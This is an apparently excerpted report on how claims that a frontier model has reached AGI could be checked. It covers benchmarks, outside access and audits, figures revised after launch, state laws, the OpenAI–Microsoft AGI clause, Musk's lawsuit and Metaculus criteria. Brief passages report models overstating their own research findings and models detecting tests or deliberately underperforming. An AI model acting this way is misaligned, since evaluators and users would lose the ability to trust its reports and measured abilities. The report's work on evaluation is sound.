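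A week-long task in METR's set also differs from a week of somebody's job because it is self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. The contractors had never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says an employee who knew it would often be faster. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. According to 新智元, how long a Remote Labor Index task takes a human is unrelated to how difficult it is for AI. The horizon is therefore good evidence of rapid progress at well-specified technical work, but it can't be converted into the share of economically valuable work that AI can do.

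The November update partly addresses this by including tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### AI research as a hard case

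AI research is a good test case because few of the usual reasons for slow automation apply to it. The work is done on computers and is very well paid, and the companies that do it have the best models before anyone else. It is far too small a part of the economy to count as most valuable work by itself. But if AI can't outperform people at AI research, a claim that it outperforms them at most work needs unusually good evidence from other kinds of work.

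Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Different experiments test different parts of this list, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on choosing experiments, which looks like one of the parts of research that should most need human judgement. On eight open-ended research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so better programming couldn't explain a better result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts, a much stricter comparison than with the average expert. The efficiency of the best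 models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A test by Epoch AI in the same month gave a much less favourable result. The researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

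These results are compatible, because a researcher can be very good at deciding which experiment would answer a question and still not come up with a new idea worth testing. The models were different too, and Opus 5.5 might have done better than Sol or Fable 5 on Epoch's task. Epoch also set a high standard, since most human researchers would not have invented that method either. The test is strong evidence that Sol and Fable 5 couldn't match a successful piece of human research, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher.

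Other studies measure how much AI helps people rather than whether it can replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot with one task, and it had no group working without AI. The speed-up also doesn't count toward meeting the Charter's definition, because a person took part throughout.

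METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A separate METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

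DeepMind's figures also show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI therefore did most of this work if measured by lines of code, but only about 12% if measured by changes made without help. The 88% includes both changes that needed a single comment and changes that an engineer mostly designed, so it doesn't measure how much human work remained, but needing a human this often fits poorly with "highly autonomous".

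### Does slow adoption count against the ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms may take decades to adopt a new technology. A defender of the September claims can therefore say that AI already outperforms people at most work, even though firms have replaced far fewer workers than one might expect. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat capability, deployment and social change as separate stages.

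Experts expect a long gap between these stages. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69 years between these two dates. If these forecasts are right, the continued employment of accountants doesn't prove that no machine can do accounting.

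But practical use also reveals abilities that tests leave out. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines why no AI had answered ordinary emails that its author received. For an email about a possible job, the AI had no information about whether he was interested or when he was free. For a follow-up to a conversation, it had no record of what the two people had discussed. These messages take a few minutes to write, well within any recent model's time horizon, so the time horizon didn't measure what prevented the automation.

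An AI that fails for lack of information may still have the ability to do the work. A brilliant new employee who couldn't open the calendar would fail too, until someone gave them access. But finding out what you need to know, remembering it and noticing when something is missing are also abilities, and good employees have them. One way to separate the two explanations is to give the AI access and see whether it still fails. Hong and colleagues did roughly this when they gave each model an account, a workspace and a new hire's background information. The models still fell short, mostly on work that needed judgement, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation.

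Another common reply is that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right surrounding software. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in basic skill, and that building the software is a large part of the challenge anyway. He wrote before Astra, but his second point still holds, because the Charter's definition is about systems, and a model can't meet it by relying on software that nobody has built.

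Slow adoption can also be a rational response to unreliable work. Suppose a project takes a designer ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes her two. If the attempt is bad, she has to do the whole project herself. With the 16% success rate from the Remote Labor Index, using AI would take her 10.4 hours on average (2 + 0.84 × 10), slightly longer than working without it. At 50% it would take seven. The AI saves time for her only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, so its ability could improve for years with little effect on her work and then start to matter quite suddenly. She would save more if she could repair bad attempts instead of discarding them, which is often possible with text and code.

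Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This shows that AI has begun to replace some paid work, but not how much, because the survey counted workers rather than hours. For some of them, the work may be an occasional translation.

Adoption is therefore better evidence of what AI can do when little else could be holding it back. In medicine and government, many other things could, so low use there is weak evidence about AI's abilities. Epoch could change its own procedures, and it began to automate basic charts once a model could make them acceptably. AI companies have even fewer obstacles, so the human help that DeepMind's code changes still needed is better explained by something the models couldn't yet do than by slow adoption.

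## What can be checked from outside the company

DeepMind reported that 88% of code changes needed a human, and nobody outside the company can check that count. Much of the evidence about AGI has the same weakness. Some achievements can be checked without trusting the company or having access to the model. Independent mathematicians, for example, checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer. But a proof shows only that a system succeeded once. A claim of AGI is about breadth and reliability, so assessing it also requires knowing what the system fails at, how often it fails and how much help it gets, and a company can keep all of that private.

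### What an outsider would need

To confirm or refute the claim that a system is AGI, an outsider needs:

1. the exact system the claim is about, in a version that stays the same during testing
2. the training data, or some way to search it for the test questions
3. held-out tests, meaning tests the developer has never seen
4. enough computing budget to run the system at its best, several times over
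5. the developer's failed runs as well as its successful ones

Outsiders can write their own held-out tests. They can usually test the released product, which may differ from the system the company measured, and they can buy some computing time. They almost never see the training data or the failed runs.

The exact system that a company tested can be hard for outsiders to get. A company keeps many versions of a model, and the product changes whenever engineers adjust its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. The company may also have tested a version that customers can't use. For example, OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench. This is a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, but people with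 ordinary accounts can't repeat the test.

### Four kinds of access

In 2026, outsiders examine models through the public interface, early access, government testing or audits. The table shows what each usually provides. It omits held-out tests, which testers can write in every case.

| | Public interface | Early access | Government testing | Audit (lowest level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | The released product | A version from before release | A version from before release, sometimes with its reasoning | Several versions, with safeguards on or off |
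| Training data | No | No | Not usually | The company's written statements about it |
| Time | Unlimited, but with limits on use | Often days | Under a week in one 2025 case | Weeks to a few months |
| Failed runs | No | No | Only if internal documents include them | Only if the company includes them |

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had access only to the public interface, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that such limited access can hide what a model can do. The product's safeguards may block a task the model could do, and usage limits may prevent testers from collecting enough results to draw a statistical conclusion.

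ARC Prize must have had early access to Astra, since it published the model's scores on launch day. Evaluators with early access often have to work fast. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Such access is usually "black-box", meaning testers send inputs and read outputs. Sometimes they can also read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. "Grey-box" access adds some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and "white-box" access adds everything else, including the ability to retrain the model.

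Companies choose who gets early access, and that can affect a model's reputation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got early access and sceptics did not. Such selection probably skews first impressions more than later judgements, because OpenAI planned to open Astra to all its paying users within days.

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and a few companies have shown government testers internal documents that other evaluators don't see. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review is voluntary and isn't a clearance, and that Europe has no check before release. The review Brockman cited at the launch is therefore not an official opinion that Astra is AGI.

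An audit can examine the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors test several versions of the model and interview key staff, but rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level takes months and adds samples of the training data, test logs and records of how the company used its computing power. Auditors also rerun some of the company's own tests. The two highest levels would involve years of oversight and aim to catch deliberate deception, but nobody can carry them out yet.

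Even audits at the lowest level are rare. One of the first was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. These audits are about safety and security, but the same access would help auditors check a claim of AGI.

### The AGI Society's review of Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, published a review of Astra on 10 September, a week after the model's release. It compared the public evidence about Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI. The review is a good example of how much an outsider can check using only published results.

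ARC Prize's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the main results from an outside tester. The other scores the society highlights came from OpenAI. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through typed commands), and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions, which Astra answered with tools). These tests are varied, but nearly all of them involve academic questions or work on a computer.

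For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they designed it. The result depends on what the designers know about the particular system, so outsiders can't judge it without their help, and each new model must be judged separately. Results from older models are therefore especially poor evidence for this test.

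The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the tests on its list would be impractical. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so someone would first have to connect Astra to a robot. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which could take longer than a model stays on sale. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures how many paid jobs a machine can do, so it has the same problems as OpenAI's Charter.

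The society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and it didn't credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which another model had found. On this evidence, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute Brockman's claim. How much evidence there is depends on the definition of AGI. A strong independent result supports the claim if AGI means learning unfamiliar tasks quickly, but there is no evidence about Astra either way if AGI requires years of study or a body.

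### The figures that changed after launch

OpenAI's own results were unstable at first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five measures had changed on the day it appeared. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it for a reason it said it couldn't disclose, and put it back later that afternoon. These are the changes for which Forlini gives figures, with Astra's FrontierMath score for comparison:

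| Result | First copy, 3 September | About 5.20 p.m. | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (internal version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

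The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. For a while, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath was 19.6 points, twice its lead in the first version. Other changes were less favorable to Astra: Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and TNW notes that two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up.

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points with the exact version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. This is plausible, and the reversals are evidence against a deliberate plan to flatter Astra. However, outsiders couldn't tell which figures were right. Only OpenAI could have known that the higher ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol.

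Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy searched the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing, for the method behind the hallucination rate. According to TNW, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the drop from 4.2% to 2%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about 2.4 points, so chance could easily produce a 2.2-point drop. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the drop would very probably mean that something in the set-up was different.

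Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was easier to settle because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published 99.9%. OpenAI gave 98.6% in its advance draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. For tests that only the company runs, Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take almost no effort. He also told Forlini that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

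### Which way the errors run

Contamination raises scores. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *a* of the rest, its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A model that can solve 60% of the problems will score 68% if a fifth of them have leaked. Leaks make less difference near the top of the scale. With the same leak, a model that scores 98% can really solve 97.5%, and even if half the problems had leaked, it could solve 96%. So memorised answers alone are unlikely to explain Astra's FrontierMath score unless most of the test leaked.

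The formula doesn't cover practice on similar problems, which can raise a score even if no question has leaked. Outsiders can't measure this effect without the training data. OpenAI acknowledged a related concern about its cybersecurity tests, which use known software flaws that Astra could have read about in training. It added two new benchmarks for that reason.

Selective reporting also raises scores. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average 2.3 points above the model's true mean, and the best of twenty will average 3.7 points above it. A company that published the best of five runs for its own model and a single run for a rival's would show an average lead of 2.3 points even if the models were equally good. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. If evaluators had lasting access to the same version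 of a model, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, they could repeat the company's runs to check.

A company can also leave out a whole test. EconoTimes noticed that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra. The model may have done badly, or OpenAI may never have run the test, and outsiders can't tell which.

Even if no runs are selectively reported, the choice of test can make a large difference. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's test but 51% on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as the model it replaced, while Epoch AI's index put it well ahead of the models OpenAI had released in the spring. These figures could all be correct, because the tests measure different things.

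A model will score lower than it could if testers give it too little time, unsuitable tools or poor instructions. Changing two harness settings tripled Sol's score on the public ARC games. Outsiders are more likely to make these mistakes because they have less money and know less about how to get good results from the model. Companies may also make them when testing a rival's model, since they have little reason to bring out its best performance.

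For these reasons, success in an outsider's held-out test is strong evidence that a system has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, unless the testers tried hard to help it succeed. When a company tests its own system, a failure is more convincing than a success. If the company's and outsiders' scores for the same ability differ, the true level will often be between them, although a contaminated test inflates the score whoever runs it. Models can also detect that they are being tested or deliberately underperform, which makes any result harder to interpret.

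Outsiders also often test a system that the company has already surpassed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that safety concerns had led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public could not test it. Outside results are therefore likely to understate what a company has built, though not what its customers can use. A company can always answer a poor result by saying that it has a better model in-house. This may well be true, but it is not a good reason to accept a claim of AGI before someone outside the company has tested that model.

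### The "Sparks" paper

A similar dispute arose in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. While OpenAI was still developing GPT-4, they had tested it on tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

Bubeck and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by making up unusual tasks, such as having GPT-4 draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to such a request, but without the training data the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen something similar. They acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

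Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiments on the same system. OpenAI gave GPT-4 further safety training before releasing it, so a different answer from the public version could mean that the paper was wrong or that the model had changed. Once GPT-4 was available, people could see that it was unusually versatile, but they still couldn't check the paper's particular results.

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites the paper as an example of firms asserting that AGI is near, and says such assertions are central to how they attract investment. Microsoft's stake was a good reason to want independent replication, but it doesn't show the results were false.

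### Who has a stake in the verdict

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else. OpenAI has Astra's training data, the results of its failed runs and internal models that outsiders can't test. If OpenAI stated a definition of AGI and said that Astra fell short of it, that would be strong evidence, because the admission would go against the company's interest. A statement that Astra qualifies is weaker evidence, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when Brockman made his remarks. DeepMind's report that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress is fairly credible because it also goes against the developer's interest, although a company might want to reassure regulators.

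Critics also have a stake in the answer. Marcus has spent years arguing that this kind of AI has serious limits, and he has a public bet with Brundage on how many of their ten tasks AI will manage by the end of 2027. Brundage works for an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies. ARC Prize will find it easier to interest people in its next benchmark if they don't regard success on the current one as proof of AGI.

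Consultants can have a similar interest. Forrester had predicted that the first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and after Astra's release it announced that this was happening. But it defined this stage as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which requires hardly any generality and is a much easier standard to meet than most definitions of AGI.

It is fairer to judge every view by how much of it other people can check than to discount the companies' views and accept everyone else's. Readers of Huang's post can confirm Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no definition, but nobody can check Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI.

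Professional evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, because they depend on companies for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues compare this to financial auditing, where the collapse of Enron showed the risk of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that will give outsiders more information about the largest AI developers, but none of the main requirements concerns general intelligence.

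California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

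New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

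Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, and don't cover social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. A company could comply with these laws and still announce that it had reached AGI without giving a definition or a test.

Among other conditions, the California law covers only models "designed for generality of output". The first large language models would have met this condition, which doesn't require human-level ability.

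The laws could still help outsiders assess a claim of AGI indirectly. Companies may have to publish summaries of tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or do AI research, and these tests are also evidence about the model's abilities. Auditors in Illinois might see unpublished results that bear on the claim, but judging it is not the purpose of the audit.

### A procedure that could work

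Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind call for held-out tests whose tasks and results an independent third party verifies. Combining this with the access that auditors can get would make it possible to check a claim of AGI, at least under a stated definition. Companies have already accepted the principle of outside confirmation, since OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A check could work as follows:

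1. The company names one version of one system and states its definition of AGI, including the range of tasks, the comparison group, the level required and the share of tasks the system must pass.
2. An independent body draws tasks at random from that range and keeps them private. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, so that others can later confirm that nobody changed the tasks.
3. The company chooses its preferred harness and settings before it sees any of the tasks. The testers also run the system in a common harness.
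4. A representative sample of the comparison group does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
5. The testers decide in advance how many runs to do and how much to spend, and they publish every result.
6. Auditors search the training data for close copies of the tasks and check that the tested version is the one the company named.
7. The company can correct factual errors in the report but can't stop its publication.

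Letting the company choose the harness reduces the risk that weak elicitation will understate its model's abilities, and fixing the number of runs guards against selective reporting. ARC Prize's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. At that price, one attempt at each of 300 tasks would cost about $103,000, and four attempts at each would cost about $410,000. Longer tasks would cost more, as would the human sample, but a company that trains models on more than 100,000 processors could afford it.

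Burnell and colleagues identify three main sources of uncertainty. Repeated runs address only one of them, that a model can give different answers to the same question. The other two are poor tasks and tests that don't isolate the ability they are meant to measure. To check for these, other researchers would need to examine the tasks after the results came out. The tasks would then no longer be private, and the next check would need new ones. Even before that, a company that runs the tests on its own computers could keep a copy.

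Some abilities also take too long to test. Nobody can find out in three weeks whether a system will remember a correction for three months, or whether it can learn a new job over half a year. Testers could use shorter tasks and assume the results carry over, but such assumptions have been unreliable for AI.

The procedure can't settle which definition is right either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Johnson objects that the Charter puts economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and other things people value. She could reasonably deny that a system was generally intelligent even if it passed every test of economically valuable work.

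No state law described here would require a company to undergo such a check, and a company confident of passing would have the most reason to volunteer. The result would also apply to only one version of the system. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a three-month check begun the day the original Astra launched would have ended when that model already had a successor.

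## Rules for declaring AGI reached in contracts, courts and forecasts

When a contract, lawsuit or forecast depends on whether AGI has been reached, somebody eventually has to say yes or no, and the choice of who decides can matter as much as the definition. No law requires an outside check on a claim of AGI, but between October 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required an independent panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights and income depended on the answer.

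### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Anything that counted as AGI would fall outside the licence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this limit through the companies' later announcements. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work, but gave no way to tell when a system had met the definition.

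| Agreement | Who decided | Criterion | Who gained from a yes | Who gained from a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences of 2019 and 2020 | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | None published beyond the Charter | OpenAI, which would keep the new technology | Microsoft, whose licence would cover it |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The same board | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profit | OpenAI, once it could pay its early investors in full | Microsoft |
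| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A contractual definition, never published | OpenAI, which would stop sharing revenue | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None; the terms run to fixed dates | Neither | Neither |

Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, describes the board's role in deciding whether AGI has been reached. According to Musk, most directors before November 2023 had no financial stake in the company. That made them better judges than OpenAI's executives would have been, but they also ran the organisation that would gain from declaring AGI reached.

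The $100 billion test comes from a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This protects investors sensibly, since Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay it in full. But it is a poor test of intelligence, because profit also depends on prices, competitors and running costs. A general system might fail because a rival sold something just as good for less, and a narrow system might pass if it was very good at placing advertisements. Somebody would also have to predict the profits, because the systems only had to be capable of generating them. OpenAI might claim they were capable long before it had earned the money.

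In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel had confirmed one, OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft would have ended. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended before the 2030 limit. But the verdict would have mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

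Under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the process. The panel therefore protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it couldn't act if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it.

OpenAI and Microsoft never published who would sit on the panel, who would choose and pay its members, what tests they would use, how much access they would have to unreleased systems or how long they could take. The companies also kept their definition of AGI private. In February 2026 they stated that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was still the profit test.

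The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April doesn't mention AGI. Through 2030, OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but now up to a total cap, which gives both companies some certainty. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman's reply to reporters in September, which Siegler quotes, supports that conclusion.

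If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, the panel would have had to examine the claim, and Microsoft would have lost money if the panel confirmed it. By September, OpenAI could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" and no one would have to verify the claim.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to have a court apply the limit on Microsoft's licence. In a complaint filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and that the licence therefore didn't cover it. He wanted the same ruling for Q\*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing.

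Musk described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which sets no performance level. As evidence, he said that GPT-4 reasoned better than average humans. He said it had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and had scored 77% on an exam for wine waiters. He also quoted the "Sparks" paper's conclusion about GPT-4. He made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know firsthand.

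This evidence shows that GPT-4 was versatile, and it was AGI under a definition with a low enough standard. But the evidence doesn't support Musk's further allegation that GPT-4 had "reached the threshold of AGI". The researchers he relied on had called GPT-4 incomplete, and exams barely test abilities such as long-term memory, where GPT-4 later scored zero on the AGI Score.

Musk had a stronger argument about who would decide. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors left. Musk argued that the new board lacked expertise in AI and had every reason to delay a finding of AGI, so that it would "always be a day away". The board did have a reason to delay, because it depended on Microsoft's money and computers, but OpenAI would also have gained from a finding that let it keep its best technology to itself. Musk also had an interest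 in the answer, since he had started a competing AI company.

OpenAI replied a week later with its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request for a specialised court to manage the case. The company's lawyers denied that it had ever had a founding agreement with Musk and rejected the AGI claim in a parenthesis, "(when it does not)". They offered no definition or test, but a procedural filing isn't the place for a scientific argument. The positions are striking after September 2026, because in 2024 OpenAI denied having built AGI and a critic said it had.

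No court chose between them. Musk filed a second lawsuit, and by October 2024 OpenAI was asking a court to dismiss it, according to *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024). The case that went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 raised questions other than whether GPT-4 was AGI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) lists them: whether Altman and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had violated it by restructuring the company, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves.

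After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely, including the one against Microsoft. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission or give "AGI" a legal meaning. The time limit probably wouldn't have stopped a claim about GPT-4, because OpenAI had released it less than a year before the first lawsuit.

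Musk said he would appeal. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) expect an appeal court to keep to the question of timing. Even if a court someday had to interpret an AGI clause, it would ask what the companies meant by the term in their contract, and its answer wouldn't bind anyone who uses the term differently.

### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasting sites publish the kind of detail that OpenAI and Microsoft kept private. On Metaculus, where users predict future events and the site scores their accuracy, each question has resolution criteria, the conditions, written in advance, that decide whether the event has happened. One long-running question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises its four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person should be able to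 meet easily:

1. pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
2. score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which uses questions that require everyday knowledge, such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
3. reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
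4. explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

A harder question concerns the first "general" AI system. Its conditions need only be achievable by some humans. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it. It needs general robotic abilities, enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and score 90% on programming problems like those used in job interviews.

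Both questions require a single system to meet all the conditions, and Metaculus expects that system to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. This partly answers the objection that passing four tests is little evidence of ability on a fifth task, because a developer can't simply combine four specialised programs. Requiring one system to meet every condition also tends to delay the date. If each of four conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met by a certain year, the chance of all four being met would be only 41%. The real figure would be higher because progress in one area usually accompanies progress in others, but the date still depends on whichever condition is met last.

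For the weaker question, that condition may be the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the system fail. Metaculus's administrators interpreted it as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, since past Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but the judges were students and online workers, so that result wouldn't be enough.

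Both questions were apparently still open in early 2026, because Sarma and colleagues treat them as forecasts and complain that the field has no resolved forecasts by which to judge its accuracy. In April, Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the harder question's criteria, gave an expected date of 2036.

A system could meet these criteria without being what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* covers this possibility, and its creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop truly new abilities could still meet every condition. Traders put the chance of such a mismatch at 76%, though there were only about seven of them. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so it reintroduces the personal judgement that resolution criteria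 are meant to replace.

The harder Turing test has a similar gap in its wording. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed. Google's tests with repeated questions showed that passing once is much weaker evidence than passing every time.

A rule's literal wording can also be too strict. A system that did every kind of mental work as well as a professional, but had never controlled a robot, would fail the harder question. If AGI is about cognitive ability, that result would wrongly imply that AGI had not been reached.

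### The Marcus–Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The list apparently follows that order.

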